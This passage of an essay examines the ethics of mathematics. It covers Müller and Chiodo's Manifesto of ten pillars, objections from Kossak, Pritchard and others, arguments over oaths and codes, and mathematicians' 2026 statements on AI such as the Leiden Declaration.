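Müller and Chiodo mention only that fairness measures can contradict each other. The people harmed are those wrongly flagged as high risk, who may spend longer in prison. Developers can't remove the contradiction, so it would be wrong to blame them for it. But they do choose which measure to satisfy, and they can tell the court which ones their program fails. Perhaps few developers knew of the conflict before the argument over the COMPAS risk score, but anyone building such a score now can foresee it.

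Chiodo worries about what happens when a developer keeps quiet. He imagines a rejected job applicant suing a company, which tells the judge it has mathematically proved its algorithm fair. The proof may cover only one definition of fairness, but few judges would dare to challenge it. Chiodo also criticises Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist who proposed one of the early definitions. Asked who is responsible for making sure that algorithms do not discriminate, she said an ethicist could answer better. Chiodo replies that ethicists are unlikely to understand the definitions. That may be true of the research papers, but percentages are enough to show how the definitions conflict, and a judge could follow this if a developer explained it.

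### Mortgages and care homes

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used a formula called the Gaussian copula to estimate how likely mortgages were to default together. The formula treated extreme losses on different mortgages as unrelated, and the banks' mathematicians relied on it even though the borrowers all depended on the same economy. When American house prices fell, the losses spread through the financial system.

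British modellers left out the agency staff who carried Covid-19 from one care home to another, and they overestimated how well the homes were shielded from the virus. When an interviewer asked one of the modellers, Ian Hall, why they had thought the homes were so well shielded, he said, "We never checked." By mid-June 2020, officials had attributed 19,394 deaths of care-home residents in England and Wales to the disease.

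### The Manifesto

In the *Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works*, Chiodo and Müller offer developers a set of questions to ask while they work. The questions follow a project from beginning to end in ten stages, or "pillars":

1. Deciding whether to begin: should the project exist, who is paying for it, and does it need mathematics at all?
2. Diversity and perspectives: whose knowledge and experience does the team lack?
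3. Handling data and information: did the team get its data legally and with consent, and is the data safe?
4. Data manipulation and inference: what can the team infer from the data, and what biases are in it?
5. The mathematisation of the problem: what is the team optimising, and what does it lose by turning the problem into mathematics?
6. Communicating and documenting the work: do other people know the assumptions, and has the team listened to experts in the field?
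7. Falsifiability and feedback loops: how would anyone find out that the results are wrong, and does the product change the thing it predicts?
8. Explainable and safe mathematics: can the team explain the product, monitor it and repair it?
9. Mathematical artefacts have politics: who might object to the product, what does it cost society and the environment, and why should the public trust it?
10. Emergency response strategies: who does what when something goes wrong?

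Each pillar fits on two pages, so that a manager can take a single sheet to a meeting. Each pillar has about three steps, each step has several questions, and each question has a set of checkboxes, more than 250 in all. For example, the first question in pillar 7's step on falsifiability is what failure would mean for the system. Under one of its checkboxes, the team works out whether a practical check or measurement could contradict the system's predictions. The checkbox ends with the reminder "Is your work falsifiable in a measurable way?"

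Chiodo and Müller do not supply the answers. They say that mathematicians might build a limitless range of things, so no algorithm could settle the ethics of all of them, and that the checkboxes are only a minimum. A team may skip a checkbox if it can explain why it is irrelevant, but failing to see why it is relevant is not enough. They want teams to read the whole document before starting and return to it throughout the project. CSER, the Cambridge centre where they wrote most of the document, advises everyone on the team to use it and warns that new users will need study or lessons.

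### Would it have caught these harms?

Pillar 5 covers the assumptions behind a calculation, so it might have exposed the mistake of squaring the probability in the Clark case. But Meadow was a witness rather than a developer, and he would have had no reason to read the Manifesto. The Manifesto would have been more useful to the cot-death researchers, because pillar 6 would have prompted them to ask whether outsiders understood the limits of their figures.

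Pillar 1 fits the A-level grades best. A team that asked "Who wins, who loses?" would probably have noticed that strong pupils at weak schools would lose and small classes at private schools would gain. It would also have had to consider an approach without mathematics. Under pillar 7, it would have asked how anyone could show that a grade was wrong. But asking whether to begin a project only helps if someone who can stop it is listening, and ministers had already decided that Ofqual should calculate grades.

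The Manifesto's advice could help or mislead developers of risk scores. One checkbox under pillar 5 warns against misleading people by calling something "provably true", which is Chiodo's worry about the company in court. But under pillar 4, Chiodo and Müller tell teams to use existing measures of bias and fairness, where possible, to check whether they have counteracted the biases in their data. A team could follow that advice and pass one measure without learning that its program fails another. The Manifesto should add a question about which measure the team chose and who is disadvantaged by that choice.

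Chiodo and Müller also wrote the Manifesto after all these events. Finding a question that matches a disaster everyone already understands is much easier than picking the right one from more than 250 before anything has gone wrong.

They call the ideas "tried-and-tested", and the description of the 2025 version repeats the phrase. They report that they have presented the pillars to students, companies and professional societies, and that one of them has used versions in advising start-ups. But there seems to be no study of whether projects that use the Manifesto cause less harm.

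They made early use of a version of the pillars at a workshop on Covid modelling in July 2020, when British universities were deciding how to reopen. That autumn, by Chiodo's account, many universities' models badly underestimated how far the virus would spread on campus. It would be useful to know whether any of those modellers had seen the pillars and, if so, what they did differently.

A common safeguard for AI systems is to leave the final decision to a person, as courts do when a judge uses COMPAS. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Müller's most direct work on AI, examines this safeguard. He wrote it with Chiodo and four others, and they presented it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They conclude that including a human in an AI system does not by itself make the system safe or settle who is legally and morally responsible for what it does.

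## How other mathematicians have answered and where they disagree

Pearson's *Part I*, an article for the Mathematical Association of America, quotes the American mathematician Reuben Hersh's 1990 view that the ethical component of pure mathematical research is "Not zero, but so small it's hard to take very seriously". But Hersh thought that if mathematicians' research had almost no ethical content, their obligations as citizens, teachers and colleagues mattered all the more.

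In *Ethics of Mathematics*, a letter to the journal that had published Hersh, Franklin (1991) replied that Hersh "misses the big one". He argued that mathematical research takes up the lives of many of the world's best thinkers, who could have been doing something useful. Unless theorems are comparable in value to medical discoveries, he wrote, it is wrong to spend a life finding them and worse to attract young people into doing so. The 2022 paper he later wrote with Müller and Chiodo raises the same question and leaves it open. It is a serious question about careers, but it applies equally to chess players and doesn't show that a theorem harms anyone.

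In the *Field Guide*, Chiodo and Müller answer that times have changed since Hersh wrote, and that every area of mathematics, pure or applied, has ethical questions. Hersh could have agreed with the second point, since he said "not zero". They disagree with him about how much those questions matter, and the 2022 paper is close to his view.

### Kossak's objection

Kossak's objection is broader and covers applied work too. He says he cares about ethical conduct and is happy to discuss it, but doesn't believe mathematics has inherent ethical issues that general ethics doesn't cover. He is criticising Chiodo and Bursill-Hall's 2018 paper on the levels of engagement, not Müller's work, though much of his criticism would apply to Müller as well.

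The strongest form of the objection is that anyone who knows it is wrong to deceive people or carelessly injure them already has every principle needed to condemn a rigged model. On this view, people who build one anyway usually lack honesty or courage, and a mathematics lecturer can't give them either.

Kossak also rejects the portrait of mathematicians in the 2018 paper as "cartoonish and false". Chiodo and Bursill-Hall describe people who avoid publicity and are uncomfortable in committee rooms. Kossak, who entered the University of Warsaw in 1972 and got to know his professors through oral exams, doesn't remember one who fitted the description. Janusz Onyszkiewicz, who taught him model theory, was interned for a year after the government imposed martial law in 1981. He became the spokesman of the Solidarity trade union, negotiated for it in the 1989 talks that led to democracy, and was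 twice minister of defence. Andrzej Zarach, who taught Kossak set theory, couldn't get an academic job in Warsaw because of his politics.

Kossak believes people learn how to behave by watching others. He says no amount of education guarantees good conduct, and gives the example of Martin Heidegger, the philosopher who joined the Nazi Party.

Kossak's memories of Warsaw in the 1970s are good evidence that mathematicians can be brave in public life, but Level 0 is about how people regard the effects of their own mathematics. Someone can risk prison for a trade union without asking what an employer will do with an algorithm. Warsaw was also an unusual place at the time, and Kossak admits that he has met mathematicians of the kind Chiodo and Bursill-Hall describe.

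The *Field Guide*'s earlier point, that a duty which binds everyone also binds mathematicians, is an argument against the view that mathematics exempts them from ordinary ethics. Kossak doesn't hold that view. He accepts the duty but denies that mathematicians need a special subject to study it.

### Borovik and Pritchard

Kossak began reading the Cambridge papers because of remarks by Alexandre Borovik, a retired Manchester mathematician. Borovik's *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics* (2026) sets out the moral issues of mathematics and the "existential choices" a mathematician may face. He calls it a manifesto, "a list of declarations" that he hopes to develop later. In a column named after the article, Devlin quotes Borovik's claim that mathematics was born as "a weapon of subjugation and tyrannic control". Devlin connects this with the beginnings of arithmetic in Sumer more than five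 thousand years ago, and finds the history convincing. But how mathematics began doesn't determine what mathematicians are responsible for today.

Keith Devlin has faced such choices. After the September 2001 attacks, he joined a project funded by the US National Security Agency to improve intelligence analysis. He then worked for the Navy on video from drones, and for the Army on tools for small missions in enemy territory. His part of the Army project was meant to reduce deaths among soldiers and local civilians, but he accepts that the whole project "clearly involved killing people".

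David Pritchard, a mathematician at the University of Strathclyde, has run workshops on professional issues for research students since 2015. Pritchard (2026), in *Mathematics and Ethics*, says that he, like Kossak, hasn't met the widespread denial that other writers report. In his experience, mathematicians who resist ethics teaching often feel strongly that mathematics already has values, and they suspect someone of smuggling in opposing ones. He finds this resistance particularly strong among people who have lived under totalitarian regimes, which Kossak's account of Poland helps explain.

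Pritchard recommends starting a conversation about ethics from what a colleague already believes mathematics is. Someone who calls it a technology can discuss who is responsible when a tool hurts people. Someone who calls it an art may say that it has no ethics, but will usually insist that mathematicians have a duty to defend it from outsiders who want to redefine what counts as good work. That is already a moral claim, so the conversation can start there.

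Pritchard warns against what he calls a deficit model, the idea that mathematicians would behave better if only they knew more history or adopted the right philosophy. He also thinks that grading colleagues' ethical engagement achieves nothing, which counts against the levels if colleagues take them as grades. His advice comes from his experience running workshops with about 170 students, not from a test of which approach works.

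### Does mathematics raise ethical issues of its own?

Two of Devlin's jobs give Kossak some support, because the moral difference between them came entirely from how the mathematics would be used. Devlin says the mathematics he developed for the Navy, a theory of what information means, was essentially the same as for the intelligence project. He had no trouble accepting the first job, but the second made him stop and think because he would be working on "weapons of war".

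Müller and colleagues concede part of Kossak's point too. They write that the most basic ethical principles are the same in mathematics as elsewhere, and they take these principles from the law and other professions' codes. They and Kossak still disagree about whether applying the principles requires mathematical knowledge.

Sometimes it clearly does, as with the reused primes in Diffie–Hellman. Müller and colleagues mention another system that can fail in this way, the one-time pad, a cipher that Claude Shannon proved to be perfectly secret. The sender writes a message m as a string of zeros and ones and adds a random key k of the same length, digit by digit and without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The encrypted message is c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ stands for this addition. Someone who intercepts c learns nothing about m except its maximum length, however much computing power they have. But the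 proof assumes that nobody uses the key twice. If a careless company encrypts two messages with the same key, an eavesdropper can add the results:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The key cancels out, leaving a mixture of two ordinary messages that a codebreaker can often separate by guessing likely words. If the company still advertises "mathematically proven" security, it is deceiving its customers. This breaks a principle of plain honesty that Kossak would recognise at once, but it takes some mathematics to notice the breach.

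A doctor's duty to tell patients about the risks of an operation is also a form of honesty, but medical students still need to be taught about it. So Kossak can be right that mathematicians need no moral principles of their own but wrong that there is nothing special to teach them.

Pritchard describes a problem that may be more specific to mathematics. People trust mathematical reasoning so much that they also trust the assumptions used to turn a real situation into equations, even though the reasoning doesn't justify those assumptions. One of his examples is the "Blue Monday" formula, a pseudo-mathematical equation for the most depressing day of the year that newspapers repeat every January. Lawyers and economists also borrow authority from technical language, but few other subjects have such a reputation for certainty. This gives mathematicians a particular reason to object when someone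 misuses that reputation.

### Would an oath, a code or a course change conduct?

Calls for an oath go back to at least 1952, when the statistician William Freeman proposed one in which statisticians would promise not to pick figures to support a false conclusion. In 2019 the mathematician Hannah Fry called for a version of medicine's Hippocratic oath. She said that medical students learn about ethics from the first day, whereas in mathematics it is "a bolt-on at best".

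Müller and colleagues tested the idea by going through a modern medical oath clause by clause. Some clauses carry over well. The doctor's promise to say "I know not" and call in a colleague becomes a promise to consult people who know the field, and the warning against overtreatment becomes one against using more mathematics than a problem needs.

They argue that the comparison with doctors fails because a mathematician has no clear patient. A doctor usually meets the patient and agrees to act in that person's interest. Someone who works on a search engine affects its users, the advertisers, the people who see the advertisements, and the employer. Their interests conflict, so a promise to put the patient first gives no guidance. Doctors and patients also mostly agree that disease is bad, while people disagree about whether a more persuasive advertisement is an improvement. Doctors can also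 lose the right to practise for serious misconduct, a penalty that doesn't exist for mathematicians.

Distance from the people affected is a weaker objection. As Müller and colleagues note, the medical oath also covers pathologists, who don't see patients.

The evidence on oaths is poor. In 2002 Jean-Pierre Brans proposed an "Oath of Prometheus" for operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, and by 2009 only 75 researchers had signed it. Müller and colleagues take this as a sign that an oath alone might not be enough. The low number suggests that few people wanted this oath, but it can't show whether those who signed behaved any better afterwards.

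An experiment on honesty is slightly more encouraging. The economists Gerald Pruckner and Rupert Sausgruber put notices on street boxes from which people could take a newspaper without paying. A reminder that theft is illegal had little effect. A moral appeal raised the average payment, but only to about a quarter of the price. Reading a notice is also a much smaller commitment than swearing an oath in public.

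One philosophical reply to the 2022 paper agrees that making all mathematicians swear an oath would not work at present, because it is unclear whom the oath would protect and what role in society they would be swearing to fill. The reply defends a voluntary oath instead. Volunteers could choose a narrow promise, such as one about how researchers treat each other, and exclude anyone who broke it. If well-known mathematicians took the oath, others might follow. This is close to Kossak's view that people learn from role models. A weakness of a voluntary oath is that the people most likely to take it are those who need it least.

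Chiodo thinks that doctors swear an oath because they are ethical, not the other way round, but he also calls an oath for mathematicians "necessary, but not sufficient". If an oath is an effect of good professional culture, it is hard to see why it should be necessary. Germany has medical ethics even though its medical students don't swear an oath.

Codes of ethics are longer and more specific than oaths, but Müller and colleagues admit there is little evidence that reading one improves behaviour in the short term. A code can even do harm by reassuring the public that a field has its ethics in hand. They still want one, partly because of its use in court, where nobody could then claim that no one had told them to consider the public. They make four recommendations:

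1. Universities and companies that employ mathematicians should write the ethics of their mathematical work into their mission statements.
2. Mathematical societies should call for a separate ethics course in every accredited degree, and for ethical exercises in the other courses.
3. The societies should work towards an international code that puts the public interest first.
4. They should investigate complaints of unethical conduct and publish their findings when they uphold one.

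Only the fourth threatens a wrongdoer with any consequence, and it would be hard to carry out. A society can embarrass an academic who cares about its opinion, but it has much less influence over a bank's data scientist who never joined it.

The second recommendation includes embedded ethics, which means teaching ethics inside ordinary mathematics courses. A lecturer explaining compound interest could ask how much people should save, or how some lenders exploit borrowers who don't understand it. *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) suggests an essay in which students pick a question from the Manifesto and look for a real project where that aspect went "terribly wrong". Embedded teaching is closer to how mathematicians already learn, and students can't avoid it by skipping an optional lecture.

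Pritchard worries about universities making ethics compulsory. If it comes between cyber-security training and the rules for PowerPoint slides, he says, people treat it as one more procedure and assume that following it puts them beyond blame. He prefers to give students a messy real situation and ask what they would do. Embedded exercises can work like that, but only if the lecturer wants the discussion and doesn't reduce it to a question with a model answer.

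Kossak's example of Heidegger shows that education can't make a person good. But a course can help well-meaning people notice dangers they would otherwise miss, such as a programmer who doesn't know that reusing a key destroys the secrecy of a one-time pad. That aim is modest, and a teacher can test for it in an exam, but it is much harder to find out whether students later speak up at work. The applause for Chiodo's first short talk shows that students wanted to hear about ethics, but it doesn't show that they went on to act differently.

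### Individuals or institutions?

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote a popular book on harmful algorithms, supports an oath for data scientists but doubts it would be enough. Müller and colleagues quote her reason, which is that "at the end of the day data scientists are not corporations". The company decides what to build and earns the profit. An employee who objects may lose her job, and the company may give the work to someone else.

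Chiodo accepts that mathematicians who object may be dismissed or, at the extreme, shut out of a whole industry, and he advises them to prepare before they act. He answers the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway by pointing out that this isn't certain. How likely it is depends on the job. A company can replace a junior analyst within weeks, but it may have to abandon a project if its only cryptographer refuses.

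Most of the 2022 recommendations are addressed to universities, companies and societies, so Müller never placed the whole burden on individuals. In 2025 he went further and turned to economic structures in *The Mathematisation of the World*. He uses "mathematisation" to mean organising social life by mathematical logic, such as abstraction and optimisation, as well as by numbers. A warehouse that treats its workers as interchangeable units is mathematised in this sense, even if no worker ever sees a score.

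If economic structures cause much of the harm, a checklist like the Manifesto is harder to defend as the main remedy. When lenders compete to predict defaults, a developer who refuses to use data about applicants' friends may only send business to a rival that uses it. A law could stop all the lenders at once. But lawmakers have to learn about the practice from somebody, and the people who build the models know about it first, so the developer still has some power. Chiodo mentions Edward Snowden, a computer contractor who disclosed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies in 2013. His disclosures led Congress to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records two years later, which he could not have done himself.

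Responsibility can be shared, though economic pressure is another reason to blame a junior employee less than the person who gave the order.

### Has the profession moved?

In 2026 mathematicians made two large public statements about AI. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which had more than 7,000 signatures a week later, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the statement appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

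The medallists worry mainly about what AI companies are doing to mathematics. A Chinese news summary, 每经网's *陶哲轩等25位菲尔兹奖得主警告：AI与数学研究目标严重错位* (2026), lists their complaints. Companies use famous problems as benchmarks, although mathematicians want understanding and not just a correct answer. Producing results rapidly leaves less time to check them and credit earlier work, and causes serious problems of attribution and plagiarism. None of these complaints is about people outside mathematics, but the summary is brief and may have left some complaints out.

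The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers did not sign the letter (Gowers 2026, *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that ideas of mathematical understanding have always evolved and that AI is another stage in that evolution. He, too, was arguing about the future of mathematics, not about harm to the public.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, from June, goes further. It grew out of a conference of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others. The International Mathematical Union, the subject's main international body, has endorsed it. Most of the Declaration also defends mathematical research. The working group asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, credit sources properly and keep humans responsible for correctness. But the group also accepts "a duty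 to care for other people and our environment", and warns that mathematicians who fail to act risk becoming complicit in technologies that threaten much more than mathematics.

The last of its eleven recommendations to individuals is to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research as well as they can and, if necessary, "withdraw from harmful work". This is a clear acceptance of responsibility for harm outside mathematics, and close to what Müller and Chiodo have been asking for. But it is only advice, and the working group gives no test for when work is harmful enough to abandon. The group says that many mathematicians did not expect their work to become entangled in problems of this size, but it doesn't say that they are to blame for anything that has already happened.

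The Declaration also describes a new way that pure mathematics can affect the world outside it. Computers can check formal proofs automatically, so AI developers can generate vast numbers of problems and train their models on the checked answers. They hope the skill will carry over to general reasoning, and companies sell some of the resulting general-purpose models for purposes such as warfare and mass surveillance. A mathematician who writes a theorem in a form that computers can check may therefore help to train a system with military uses, whatever the theorem is about. This makes pure mathematics less isolated than it was in 1990, when Hersh described it as an ivory tower. Still, one proof among so many makes almost no difference to the finished model, and its author can't foresee who will be hurt. Someone who takes a job producing such proofs for an AI company knows much more about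 how they will be used and has a much better chance to ask.
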